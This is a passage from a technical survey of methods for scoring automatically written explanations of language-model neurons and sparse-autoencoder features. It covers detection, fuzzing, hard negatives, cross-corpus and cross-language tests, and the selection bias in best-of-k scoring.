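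*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different method. It checks 18 metrics with two sanity tests, one for missing labels and one for extra labels, which correspond roughly to explanations that are too narrow and too broad. Correlation passes both tests, but top-and-random sampling does not. The usual simulation score is therefore weak more because of how the contexts are chosen than because of its formula.

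### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues argue that predicting exact strengths is mostly unnecessary for SAE features. A feature is inactive on nearly all text, so knowing when it is active at all accounts for most of its variation. Detection asks only for this. The scorer sees the explanation and five contexts at a time, in random order and with nothing marked, and answers 1 or 0 for each. The score is the balanced accuracy:

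BA = ½ × (share of activating contexts judged correctly + share of non-activating contexts judged correctly)

Measuring accuracy separately on activating and non-activating contexts, then averaging the two, matters when the groups differ in size. EleutherAI's early tests used 50 activating and 20 non-activating contexts. A scorer that labeled every context as activating would be right 71% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would be 0.5, the same as chance.

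Van der Ben and colleagues compute detection scores differently. They compare the strongest activating contexts with random ones and report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen activating context ranks above a randomly chosen non-activating one. Their scores are not directly comparable with balanced accuracies, even though chance is 0.5 on both.

Here is a small scoring set for the "stop" component, again with invented data:

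| Top-activating contexts | Random contexts |
|---|---|
| Please don't stop now | They walked to the river |
| We don't stop at weekends | Prices rose again in March |
| She won't stop calling | The soup needs more salt |
| I can't stop laughing | His office is upstairs |
| They wouldn't stop him | My sister plays the cello |

If the scorer applies each explanation without mistakes, the results are as follows:

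| Explanation | Activating contexts judged correctly | Random contexts judged correctly | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "the word stop" | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1.0 |
| B: "stop after a negation" | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1.0 |
| "stop after don't" | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0.7 |
| "any English sentence" | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0.5 |

Detection gives lower scores to the narrow explanation and to one so broad that it covers everything, but it gives A and B the same perfect score. Although the formula penalises broad and narrow explanations alike, A can lose points only on a non-activating context that contains "stop", and none of the random contexts does. Simulation does not separate A and B either, because they pick out the same tokens in all ten contexts.

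Larger random samples help little, because random contexts rarely resemble the activating ones. Boggust and colleagues use 50 activating contexts and 50 non-activating contexts taken from examples collected for other features. They, too, expect slightly broad explanations to score well on detection and narrow ones to score badly.

Unlike detection, fuzzing requires the scorer to know which token is active. The scorer again sees five contexts at a time, now with some tokens marked, and has to say for each context whether every marked token fits the explanation. The score is also the balanced accuracy, here over correctly and incorrectly marked contexts.

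The difficulty of the test depends on where the incorrect marks go. EleutherAI originally put them on inactive tokens inside activating contexts. For each feature it used 70 activating contexts, of which it marked 50 correctly and 20 incorrectly, with as many marks in each incorrect one as the contexts had on average. When the researchers looked through the results, they found that the scorer failed badly at spotting the incorrect marks. Later versions, including those of Neuronpedia and Boggust and colleagues, put them in non-activating contexts instead. This makes the task easier, because a scorer can then reject many contexts by their topic alone. (The number or position of the marks can also give the answer away without the explanation, as Chen found.)

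Fuzzing lowers the score of a narrow explanation because the scorer rejects correct marks on tokens the explanation doesn't cover. It lowers the score of a broad explanation only if an incorrect mark lands on a token that fits the explanation. For A, the mark would have to land on an inactive "stop", which is just as unlikely to come up as in detection. Fuzzing can even give a higher score than detection to an explanation that identifies the right tokens but omits their context, because the marks already show the scorer where to look.

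Paulo and colleagues tried two further tests that need no written answers from the scorer. The embedding test, which compares the explanation and each context in meaning, uses a model with only 400 million parameters and costs about $50 for 100,000 features. Surprisal scoring asks whether the explanation makes a context easier to predict. For a context x and an explanation z, it computes

log P(x | z) − log P(x | z₀)

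where z₀ is the stand-in explanation "Various unrelated sentences". A good explanation should raise the probability of activating contexts more than that of others. For both tests the score is the AUC, so they share detection's dependence on the choice of non-activating contexts.

### Writing new text from the explanation

Generation turns the task around. The scorer sees only the explanation and writes new texts that should activate the component. The subject model then reads them, and the score is

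number of texts that activate the component / number of texts written

EleutherAI had the scorer write ten texts from each of 300 explanations of GPT-2 features. For a significant fraction of the explanations, the texts did not activate the feature. EleutherAI suggests that either the scorer wrote poor examples or the explanations left out context that the feature needs to activate.

SASC, which Atkinson and Feucht describe, also accounts for how strongly the component activates. It takes the component's average activation on texts written to match the explanation, subtracts its average on unrelated text, and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the activations. A score of 1 means the average activation was one standard deviation higher on the matching texts than on unrelated text.

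Generation penalises broad explanations, because some of the texts that fit them will leave the component inactive, but it does not penalise narrow explanations. Ten variations on "don't stop" would all activate the "stop" component, so "stop after don't" would get a perfect score even though it misses every other negation.

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, developed a graded version of this test called clarity. The scorer writes texts in response to 15 requests, and a program removes the duplicates and compares the component's activations on them with its activations on ordinary text from a corpus:

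clarity = |2 × AUC − 1|

Here, AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen written text activates the component more strongly than a randomly chosen corpus text, with ties counting as half. If the explanation doesn't help, the AUC is 0.5 and clarity is 0. If every written text activates the component more strongly than every corpus text, both are 1. Clarity uses an absolute value so that neurons that signal a concept with low values instead of high ones can also score well.

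One SAE feature in their study responds to the idiom of having something "under one's belt", but its explanation was just "belt". This was close enough to fit the feature's natural examples but too broad for writing new ones, because an ordinary sentence about a belt does not activate the feature. The explanation therefore scored low on clarity, while its other scores were high.

This seems to be a common problem in large SAEs. Boggust and colleagues scored explanations for two SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, one with 16,000 features and one with 65,000. With the delimited prompt, average clarity fell from 0.59 for the smaller SAE to 0.45 for the larger, while detection stayed almost the same, at 0.86 and 0.85. Puri and colleagues found a similar drop in clarity between SAEs of these sizes. They suspect that larger SAEs divide concepts more finely, so a slightly wrong explanation no longer describes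 anything that activates the feature. Such errors barely lower detection scores when the contexts are random.

### Responsiveness and purity

The other activation-based measures in *FADE* use existing text. For each component, Puri and colleagues draw 500 contexts. Fifty have the strongest activations, and the other 450 come in equal numbers from four bands of the activation range, including the bottom half. The scorer rates each context 0 if it doesn't express the explanation, 1 if it partly does and 2 if it clearly does. A program discards contexts rated 1 and treats those rated 2 as matching and those rated 0 as not matching. If fewer than 15 match, it draws another 500.

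Responsiveness uses the same formula as clarity, but compares the activations of matching and non-matching contexts. Purity is the average precision. A program sorts the contexts from the highest activation to the lowest and moves a cutoff down the list, one context at a time:

purity = Σ (Rⱼ − Rⱼ₋₁) × Pⱼ

At cutoff j, Pⱼ is the share of contexts above the cutoff that match the explanation, and Rⱼ is the share of all matching contexts that are above the cutoff. R rises only when the cutoff passes a matching context, so purity is the average of P at those points.

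The two measures can give very different results for the same contexts. Suppose the "stop" component is also active on the names of railway stations, and we are testing explanation B, which doesn't mention stations. Out of 100 contexts, the five with the highest activations contain station names, the next five contain "stop" after a negation and so match B, and the component is inactive in the other 90. Each matching context has a higher activation than 90 of the 95 non-matching ones, so the AUC is about 0.95 and responsiveness is 0.89. Purity is much lower because the five station names rank above every matching context. The values of P at the five matching contexts are 1/6, 2/7, 3/8, 4/9 and 5/10, and purity is their average, 0.35.

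Purity is therefore the better measure of whether an explanation covers only part of what a component responds to. Five exceptions among 95 non-matching contexts barely lower responsiveness, even when they are the five strongest activations of all. The sanity tests in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* support this conclusion. AUC, on which responsiveness and clarity are based, fails them, while the area under the precision-recall curve, which average precision estimates, passes. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* also tested metrics on neurons whose correct explanation is known, and this area was among the three best, along with correlation and a close variant of correlation.

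Both measures also fall when an explanation is far too broad, because many of the contexts that match it have low activations. Puri and colleagues show an example of a feature with such an explanation. Boggust and colleagues expect the measures to fall only a little when an explanation is slightly too broad. These views are compatible because a very broad explanation matches many ordinary contexts in the sample, while only near misses reveal that an explanation is slightly too broad, and a sample of a few hundred contexts may contain none.

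A high simulation score does not guarantee high purity. Puri and colleagues examined published explanations of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, written by an explainer trained on explanations that had scored high on a simulation-based test. The top tenth by simulation score had only slightly better clarity and responsiveness than the rest, and worse purity. One neuron's explanation, which listed names such as "Bryson" and "Brianna", scored 0.77 in simulation and did well on clarity and responsiveness, but its purity was close to zero. The neuron does respond to such names, but the explanation omits that it is also active on the word "is" in certain contexts and on some patterns in computer code.

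These tests are not much more expensive than detection. Using GPT-4o mini as the scorer, Puri and colleagues estimated $0.0012 per feature for writing texts and $0.003 for rating contexts, or about $420 for 100,000 features. Running the subject model added roughly $2,400, in a setup that they had not optimised. (*FADE* also has a measure called faithfulness, which concerns a component's effect on the output.)

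### How far the tests agree

Paulo and colleagues scored the same 800 explanations with five tests and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the explanations in the same order. They also asked people to rate 81 explanations against about 700 contexts, using four options that ranged from "not related to the text" to describing the activation of the tokens. Each explanation's human score is its average rating over at least five contexts.

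| | Detection | Simulation | Embedding | Surprisal | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Detection | | 0.44 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Simulation | | | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| Embedding | | | | 0.79 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | | | | | 0.34 |

Tests that depend on individual tokens agree with each other, as do tests that judge whole contexts. Fuzzing falls between the two groups, and its scores track those of both simulation and detection fairly well. It costs about a fifth as much as the cheaper form of simulation, so it is a reasonable replacement for simulation when ranking many explanations.

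Some of the disagreement comes from the scorer. For a subset of 100 features, Paulo and colleagues ran simulation with Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of Llama 70B. Simulation's correlation with fuzzing rose from 0.69 to 0.75, and its correlation with detection rose from 0.31 to 0.38. The remaining disagreement is large enough to suggest that the tests measure different things.

For example, one feature is active on phrases such as "is needed" in "This is needed because". Its explanation, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer recognised such verbs when they were marked. It had little basis for judging unmarked text, because linking verbs appear almost everywhere and the explanation left out which ones activate the feature.

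Another feature responds to web addresses that contain a query. Its explanation scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 in simulation, where the scorer had to decide which parts of the address were active. The fuzzing score is the relevant one for a researcher who only wants to know what kind of text the feature responds to, and by that measure the explanation is good, but it is nearly useless for predicting activations token by token.

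The human ratings are encouraging, but they reveal little about broad explanations. People judged how well an explanation fits a given context, and "the word stop" fits every context in which the "stop" component is active. OpenAI also checked that people prefer explanations with higher simulation scores, according to Atkinson and Feucht. It was concerned that an explanation might help the scorer in a way that people could not understand. This also tests whether explanations make sense to people, and a broad explanation can still make sense to them.

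A test should also give similar scores when nothing important has changed. Van der Ben and colleagues reworded each explanation and measured how much of the variation in scores still came from stable differences between features. In their two subject models, the share was 86% and 93% for simulation and 82% and 93% for detection, but only 24% and 27% for fuzzing. When they instead drew a new random set of activating examples, the share dropped to about zero for simulation and purity, and fuzzing had the highest share of the four tests, at 35% and 16%. Fuzzing agrees best with human ratings across many features, but rewording a single feature's explanation can change its fuzzing score considerably.

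## When an explanation fits its examples and fails elsewhere

An explainer is given a few dozen contexts, but its explanation makes a prediction about every text the subject model could read. It can fit all of those contexts and still be wrong about much other text. Its score may not reveal the problem, since the scoring contexts usually resemble the ones the explainer was given.

### How explanations go wrong

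The table shows six common errors for the component that is active on "stop" after a negation. The examples are invented.

| Error | Explanation | Text that reveals the error |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad | "the word stop" | "The bus will stop here": inactive |
| Too narrow | "stop after don't" | "She won't stop calling": active |
| A trait the examples share by accident | "complaints about phone calls", if the sampled contexts happen to be about calls | "The rain didn't stop": active |
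| One of several meanings | "stop after a negation", if the component also responds to railway stations | "We met at Paddington": active |
| True only of strong activations | "stop after a contraction like don't or won't" | "They never did stop": weakly active |
| True only of one corpus | "encouragement to keep dancing", if the corpus consists of song lyrics | "The driver did not stop", in a court report: active |

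A larger sample from the same corpus corrects only some of these errors. It will include contexts that have nothing to do with phone calls, but if the corpus contains only song lyrics, the sample will never include a court report.

Even explanations written by people are often too broad. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) examines 722 SAE features that researchers had labelled by hand, and finds only 235 different labels. The most common label, "plural nouns", applies to 101 features, so a reader who knows only the label would predict the same activations for all of them. But the researchers' notes describe some of these features more narrowly, as active in algebra or in scientific text. Some repetition may be harmless, because features in different layers can respond to the same text.

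Vague wording can also leave an explanation's scope unclear. Huang and colleagues found the phrase "related to" in more than 30% of OpenAI's explanations of GPT-2 XL neurons. One explanation, "mentions of pizza and related food items", could include all Italian food or only pizza toppings. Another vague explanation is "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". If the neuron is inactive on question marks, it is hard to say whether this explanation is wrong.

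A feature's additional meanings are easy to miss when they activate it only weakly. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that some polysemanticity "may be hiding in low activations" of SAE features. If so, an explanation based on the strongest contexts could describe one meaning correctly and leave out the rest. Ronge and colleagues also had difficulty telling features with similar themes apart when they tried to reproduce Anthropic's results with SAEs for Llama 3.1.

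### Three strengths of test

A test can reveal an error in an explanation only if it includes text where the component activates differently than the explanation predicts. How likely it is to include such text depends mostly on where the test text comes from.

The weakest test reuses the examples from which the explanation was written. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind used this test in *Jumping Ahead* to compare three types of SAE. They gave Gemini Flash sequences of text with each token's activation and had it write an explanation. They then had it predict the activations in the same sequences without the true values. An explanation can do well on this test by describing something that only those sequences share, such as the phone calls in the table above.

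For comparison, Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran the same test on an untrained SAE with random weights. It scored much lower than the trained SAEs, but its average score was still clearly above zero. Reusing the examples may account for part of that score, and part may be real, since even a random direction responds to some kinds of text more than others. The test could rank types of SAE, since they all had the same advantage, but it could not show whether any explanation held for new text.

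A stronger test uses held-out contexts of the same kind, as most published simulation, detection and fuzzing scores do. This exposes traits that the explainer's examples shared by accident, but not patterns that are true only of the corpus, and it seldom shows that an explanation is too broad.

The strongest tests use contexts from a different source, such as another corpus or language, or contexts chosen or written to refute the explanation. These tests take more work, and a failure can be harder to interpret because the component may be at fault instead of the explanation.

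### Hard negatives

Candidate A, "the word stop", and candidate B, "stop after a negation", both had a balanced accuracy of 1.0 on five activating contexts and five random ones. Suppose a researcher adds five hard negatives:

- The bus will stop here
- You can stop at the next corner
- We got off at the last stop
- The rain may stop soon
- She had to stop for petrol

The component is inactive in all five. A scorer that applies A correctly will say that each of them activates it, so it now misjudges five of the ten non-activating contexts:

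A: ½ × (5/5 + 5/10) = 0.75

B: ½ × (5/5 + 10/10) = 1.0

The size of the difference depends on how many of the non-activating contexts are hard negatives:

| Non-activating contexts | A: "the word stop" | B: "stop after a negation" | "stop after don't" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 random | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 95 random, 5 hard | 0.975 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 5 random, 5 hard | 0.75 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| 5 hard | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

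A does no better than chance with hard negatives alone, but looks almost perfect again when 95 random contexts are added. Reporting the two scores separately is therefore more informative than mixing the contexts. The score of "stop after don't" stays the same because its mistakes are all on activating contexts, so only a different choice of activating contexts could change it.

B could still be wrong. In "Don't miss your stop", "stop" comes after a negation, but the negation applies to "miss". If the component is inactive there, B is too broad as well. A set of hard negatives rules out only the alternatives it covers.

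For real features, hard negatives lower the scores considerably. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* uses up to 50 of them per feature, taken from contexts that activate a feature with a similar direction. The table gives average detection scores, measured as AUC, for randomly chosen features from standard SAEs in eight subject models:

| Explainer and scorer | Random negatives | Hard negatives |
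|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B explains, Mistral Small 24B scores | 0.79 | 0.68 |
| Mistral Small 24B explains, Qwen2.5 32B scores | 0.76 | 0.68 |

Chance is 0.5, so the scores lose between 30% and 40% of their advantage over chance. They fall in all eight models, whichever language model writes the explanations. Evidently, much of what these explanations convey is the text's general subject, which is enough to reject a random context but not one from a neighbouring feature.

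The explainer may not cause all of the drop. Two features with similar directions may respond to almost the same text, like some of the 101 features labelled "plural nouns", so there may be no short description that distinguishes them. The lower score is still more realistic for someone who wants to use the explanation to tell similar features apart.

### An audit of OpenAI's best explanations

Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's explanations on text chosen to reveal both kinds of error. They drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 whose explanations had simulation scores of at least 0.8, so the audit covers only explanations that did very well on OpenAI's own test.

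For each explanation, the researchers prepared two sets of sentences. For the first, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that the explanation covers and put each one in a sentence. If the explanation is "days of the week", for example, the neuron should be active on every day in the list. For the second, the researchers searched a large corpus for text that activates the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the explanation covers it. They checked the results by hand and found that over 95% of the sentences were valid. GPT-3.5 made most of its mistakes on explanations about spelling, so they used a program for those.

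The first set gives the precision and the second gives the recall. F1 combines them into one number:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Average precision was 0.64, recall 0.50 and F1 0.56. More than a third of the phrases that an explanation covered did not activate the neuron, and half of the phrases that activated the neuron were not covered by its explanation. The explanations did contain information about their neurons, since pairing them with random neurons gave an F1 of 0.

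A single explanation can be both too broad and too narrow. The neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia that mentions no day. A neuron labelled "years, specifically four-digit years" was active on 1959 but not on 2003, and one labelled "color-related words" was inactive on "magenta".

The audit counted a neuron as active at any activation above zero, while OpenAI's explainer was given only strong activations. This may understate the explanations' recall, because a neuron can be weakly active on text that has little to do with its main pattern. But the same rule makes their precision look better, since even a weak activation counts as a success, and a stricter cutoff could only have lowered the precision of 0.64.

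Among the 300 explanations, those with higher simulation scores did not tend to have higher F1 (the correlation was −0.1). All of the simulation scores were between 0.8 and 1, and correlations tend to be small when one quantity varies so little. Simulation scores may therefore still help distinguish good explanations from bad ones across all neurons, but this result suggests that they don't help in choosing among the highest-scoring explanations.

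### How a wrong explanation gets a near-perfect score

Huang and colleagues use a simple example to explain how high simulation scores and low precision can go together. Suppose that a neuron is active only on "2000", and its explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". The explanation is wrong about half of what it describes, so its precision is 0.50. The error can affect OpenAI's score only if "2001" appears somewhere in the scoring set, which consists of the five strongest contexts and five random ones. If n% of the contexts in the corpus contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random contexts does is

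1 − (1 − n%)⁵ ≈ 5n%

If one context in 1,000 contains "2001", then n is 0.1 and the chance is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%. The other 99.5% of the time, the random contexts don't reveal the problem. Even if one context in 100 contained "2001", the chance would be only 4.9%. At one in 1,000, a researcher would need about 3,000 random contexts for a 95% chance of seeing "2001" at least once.

The formula leaves out the five strongest contexts, which all contain "2000". A text that mentions 2000 is more likely than most to mention 2001 too, so the real chance of seeing the error is somewhat higher than the formula gives.

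But a single "2001" in the scored text would make little difference to the score. Suppose each context has 64 tokens, and each of the five strongest contains one "2000", all with the same activation. The scorer predicts these perfectly, but also predicts the same activation for one "2001", where the neuron's activation is zero. The correlation falls from 1 to about 0.91, still well above 0.8. In the audit by Huang and colleagues, half of the phrases taken from this explanation would be "2001", and the neuron would be inactive on all of them.

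### Whether the model uses what the explanation describes

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the explanations identify neurons that affect the model's output. They copied a neuron's activation from one run of the model into another. For example, a researcher runs the model on "The year after 2000 is" and records the neuron's activation, then runs it on "The year after 2023 is" with the recorded activation in place of the neuron's own. If the neuron carries the year, the model should output 2001 instead of 2024.

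The experiments covered explanations about numbers, verbs, expressions of time and locations, which account for about 80,000 of OpenAI's explanations. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, choosing the right tense of a verb and naming a country's capital. Since one neuron may have little effect alone, the researchers replaced the activations of many neurons at once. They selected these neurons by the scores of their explanations, at random, or by how closely their activations followed the relevant words.

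The neurons selected by their explanations had about the same effect as random ones, except for numbers, where their effect was larger. The neurons selected by their activations had a much larger effect on every task. In the first layer, the top 20% of these accounted for 80% of the effect of all the layer's neurons. So the model had neurons that mattered for these tasks, but OpenAI's explanations mostly didn't help find them. The researchers found no task on which changing a single neuron had the predicted effect.

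### Patterns that hold in only one corpus

Huang and colleagues used mostly ordinary English text. A different corpus can produce a completely different explanation. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues found this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), before researchers used language models as explainers. BERT is an earlier Google language model that can represent a whole sentence as a list of 768 numbers. The team treated each number as a neuron, ran about 625,000 sentences from four corpora through the model, and read the ten sentences from each corpus with the highest activations.

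For neuron 221, the strongest sentences had a clear pattern in each of these three corpora:

| Corpus | Strongest sentences for neuron 221 |
|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | Questions about the meaning of songs |
| Passages from Wikipedia | Events introduced by an exact date |
| Novels | People taking an object out of a pocket, coat or briefcase |

Someone who had read only the Quora questions could reasonably have called this a neuron for songs, and reading more of them would probably have confirmed that explanation. Across the four corpora, the researchers found an average of 2.5 different patterns per neuron.

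Two annotators also read sets of ten sentences without knowing which sets were random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 82% of the sets for random directions, but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences. A clear pattern in the text that most strongly activates a component is therefore weak evidence that the component has a special role, because an arbitrary direction would usually show one too.

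Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons for the illusion. The corpora occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction differ in kind between corpora. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the ten furthest sentences often resemble each other whatever the direction represents. Finally, people differ in how readily they see patterns. One annotator reported 40 patterns for 25 directions, while another reported 23 patterns for 40 directions. A language model used as an explainer may have a similar problem, since it is prompted to find a pattern whether or not there is one.

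Some patterns held in all four corpora. The researchers checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation. It did for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs in each corpus, but for only 1.9% in all four. That is still far more than chance would produce. Many of the words in those pairs were very common, such as "can", "is" and "are".

These results come from one layer of an old model and concern neurons and random directions, not SAE features. Paulo and colleagues later found similar median scores for SAE features on two large web corpora, but both corpora are broad mixtures of text, unlike a collection of novels or Quora questions. Similar scores within each corpus also do not show that an explanation written from one corpus would hold in the other. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several corpora, and their results suggest that the corpora should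 differ as much as possible.

### The same meaning in another language

A translation changes the words of a text but keeps its meaning, so it is a good test of explanations that describe a subject. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, used Serbian, which can use either the Latin or the Cyrillic alphabet. A program can convert text from one alphabet to the other letter by letter, without changing anything else.

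Karne ran 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian through Gemma 3 27B. The test covered SAE features that were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version of it, which suggests that they respond to meaning. The features' labels came from Neuronpedia, and a language model removed those that described the form of the text instead of its content. If the remaining labels are correct, each feature should be active on every version of the sentence. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the feature was inactive, for the earliest and latest layers tested.

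| Layer | Reworded English | Original Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

In layer 53, the features failed to activate on Serbian about four times as often as on reworded English. They failed on Cyrillic text 1.35 times as often as on the same sentences in Latin script. One feature labeled "Olympic athletes" was active on three of the four versions of a sentence about a visually impaired Polish skier, but inactive on the Cyrillic version.

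The gap between English and Serbian is probably exaggerated, because every feature had to be active on an English and a Russian version to enter the test, which favored those languages. The comparison between the two Serbian alphabets does not have this problem. Karne also checked only the last token of each sentence, so a feature active earlier in the sentence could count as a miss.

A manual check of some of the missed features found that their labels were mostly accurate for the text that activated the features most strongly, but left out that the features were less reliable in Serbian. Someone using a feature labelled "violent content" to monitor a model, for example, might catch such content in English but miss it in a language that was rare in the training data.

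### Text written to refute an explanation

Another corpus or language may still contain the same misleading clues. For example, researchers look for features that respond to reasoning by comparing activations on worked solutions to problems with activations on ordinary text. A feature that is more active on the solutions could be responding to reasoning, or only to phrases that often come with it, such as "Let's break down". New solutions would contain the same phrases, so researchers could not tell which from an ordinary held-out test.

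Token injection tests whether a feature responds to particular phrases or to reasoning. Researchers take a few of the tokens on which the feature is most active and insert them into text that contains no reasoning. If the feature becomes active, it can activate without reasoning. In experiments on Gemma 3 models and a DeepSeek model, researchers inserted about three tokens into 64-token passages. They tested the 100 features that best separated reasoning from other text in each combination of model, layer and dataset. Depending on the combination, 45% to 90% of these features became significantly more active, though the increase was small for some.

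For a sample of the remaining features, Gemini 3 Pro wrote two kinds of counterexamples. It first hypothesized which pattern activated a feature, then wrote text that had this pattern but no reasoning. This text counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature more than half as strongly as the reasoning example with the highest activation. Gemini also paraphrased reasoning examples while keeping the reasoning intact. A paraphrase counted if its activation fell below 5% of that same maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds and could stop early once it had three counterexamples of each kind. It examined 248 features and classified none of them as a real reasoning feature.

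This test is hard to pass, because in ten rounds of attempts Gemini could probably find a few counterexamples even for a feature that tracks reasoning fairly well. Gemini also made the final classification itself. The results show that "reasoning" would be an unreliable label for these features, but the models could still represent reasoning internally, perhaps across many features at once.

The two kinds of counterexample reveal different errors. Text that has the pattern but no reasoning can show that a label leaves out much of what activates the feature. Reworded reasoning can show that the label covers text that doesn't activate the feature, an error that a test using only text that doesn't match the label would miss. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026), which includes experiments with SAEs on photographs, makes a similar point about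 unfamiliar inputs. A feature may be inactive on all of them and still detect the concept poorly where it occurs.

### When the feature itself has gaps

A counterexample shows that an explanation does not match a feature's activations, but it does not show why. The explainer may have misidentified a consistent pattern. Or the feature may activate on some texts but not on others that seem just like them, in which case no reasonable explanation would fit.

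To separate these possibilities, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, left out the explanation. They gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 activating contexts for a feature and asked for ten new texts like them. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. In early trials, they had also included an automatically generated explanation in the prompt, but this made the new texts less likely to activate the feature. They suspect that the explanations were sometimes too general.

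Most features did well, but some that seemed easy to interpret clearly did not. In an SAE with about a million features for Gemma 2 2B, 1,347 of the features tested had an automatic interpretability score of at least 0.9. Of these, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that were active on a fifth or fewer.

To check whether the new texts were poor imitations, Tian and colleagues asked people to compare them with the originals. The annotators could not distinguish 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a feature from its real activating contexts, compared with 83% when the texts were themselves real activating contexts. The failures therefore seem to come mostly from the features rather than the new texts. The researchers had excluded rare features and those that were often inactive on shortened versions of their own examples. This removed 79% of the features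 in the largest SAEs, so the results may not apply to more complex features.

One known cause of such gaps is feature absorption. If an SAE has one feature for mathematics and another for algebra, both could be active on a text about algebra. But training rewards the SAE for using few features at once, so the mathematics feature may become inactive wherever the algebra feature is active. An accurate explanation would then be "mathematics, except algebra". The explainer is unlikely to write this if it sees only activating contexts, because they wouldn't show that algebra is missing.

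## Selecting, revising and training for better explanations

An explainer given the same prompt twice will often write two different explanations, so researchers can collect several candidates and keep the one with the highest score. They can also revise a candidate after testing it on new text, or train the explainer on explanations that scored well. All of these methods raise scores, but part of the increase may not reflect better explanations if researchers use the same test to improve the explanations and to evaluate them.

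### Keeping the best of several candidates

In best-of-k selection, the explainer writes k candidate explanations for a component, the scorer tests each one on the same contexts, and a program keeps the one with the highest score. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) shows five candidates for one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B. Four, including "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", had simulation scores between 0.01 and 0.28. The fifth, a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86. If the explainer had written only one candidate, it would probably have been a low-scoring one.

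The winner in that example was far ahead, but chance affects the outcome more when candidates are closer together. Suppose ten candidates are equally good, and a scorer using any of them judges 70% of all possible contexts correctly. If the researcher tests each candidate on 20 contexts, the scorer will by chance judge more than 14 correctly with some candidates and fewer with others. The researcher then keeps the candidate with the highest score, which is only the luckiest of the ten.

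The size of this effect depends on how much a score varies by chance. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation of a score p measured on n contexts is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 20) ≈ 0.102

The largest of ten random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner's expected score is

0.70 + 1.54 × 0.102 ≈ 0.86

An exact calculation, which accounts for scores being whole numbers out of 20, gives 0.85. With 200 contexts, the standard deviation falls to 0.032 and the winner appears to reach about 0.75, though its true accuracy is 0.70 in both cases. More candidates make the problem worse, because the multiplier rises from 1.54 for ten candidates to 2.25 for fifty.

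In practice, candidates differ in quality, so selection usually also brings some real improvement. The table includes a case where the ten candidates' true accuracies vary around 0.70 with a standard deviation of 0.10.

| Contexts used for selection | Equally good candidates: winner's score | Their true accuracy | Varying candidates: winner's score | Winner's true accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
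| 20 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| 200 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.85 |

When candidate explanations vary in quality and are scored on 20 contexts, only about half of the apparent gain from choosing the highest-scoring one is real. With 200 contexts, nearly all of the gain is real, and the chosen explanation is also better, because a mediocre candidate less often scores highest by luck.

Candidates for the same component rarely make independent errors. They come from the same explainer, and a context that misleads the scorer under one explanation may well mislead it under another. If ρ is the correlation between the candidates' errors, the expected score of the winner among equally good candidates becomes

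0.70 + 1.54 × 0.102 × √(1 − ρ)

At a correlation of 0.5, this is 0.81 instead of 0.86. At a correlation of 1, all ten candidates get the same score, so selection adds no bias but also can't improve anything.

Scoring can also fail to reveal an error that all the candidates share. Suppose a component activates on "stop" only after a negation, but all ten candidates are variations on "the word stop". They will all get a perfect score on a set that has no hard negatives, and choosing among them won't produce the correct explanation.

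Scoring the winning explanation again on contexts that played no part in writing or choosing it removes the selection bias. Best-of-k selection therefore needs three sets of contexts: one for the explainer, one for choosing the winner, and one for the final score. The final set can be used only once, because a researcher who switches to the runner-up after a disappointing score has used that set for selection. Even a fresh set can't reveal an error that the candidates share if its contexts are the same kind as those in the other two sets.

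### Describing every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B

Choi and colleagues work at Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for understanding AI systems. They used best-of-k selection to describe all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and trained models to make both writing and scoring cheaper. Neurons in this model can take strongly negative as well as positive values, so each one has two descriptions. The procedure had six steps:

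1. A program recorded activations on a million chat conversations and a large sample of web text. It divided the text into three equal parts, for writing, selection and final testing.
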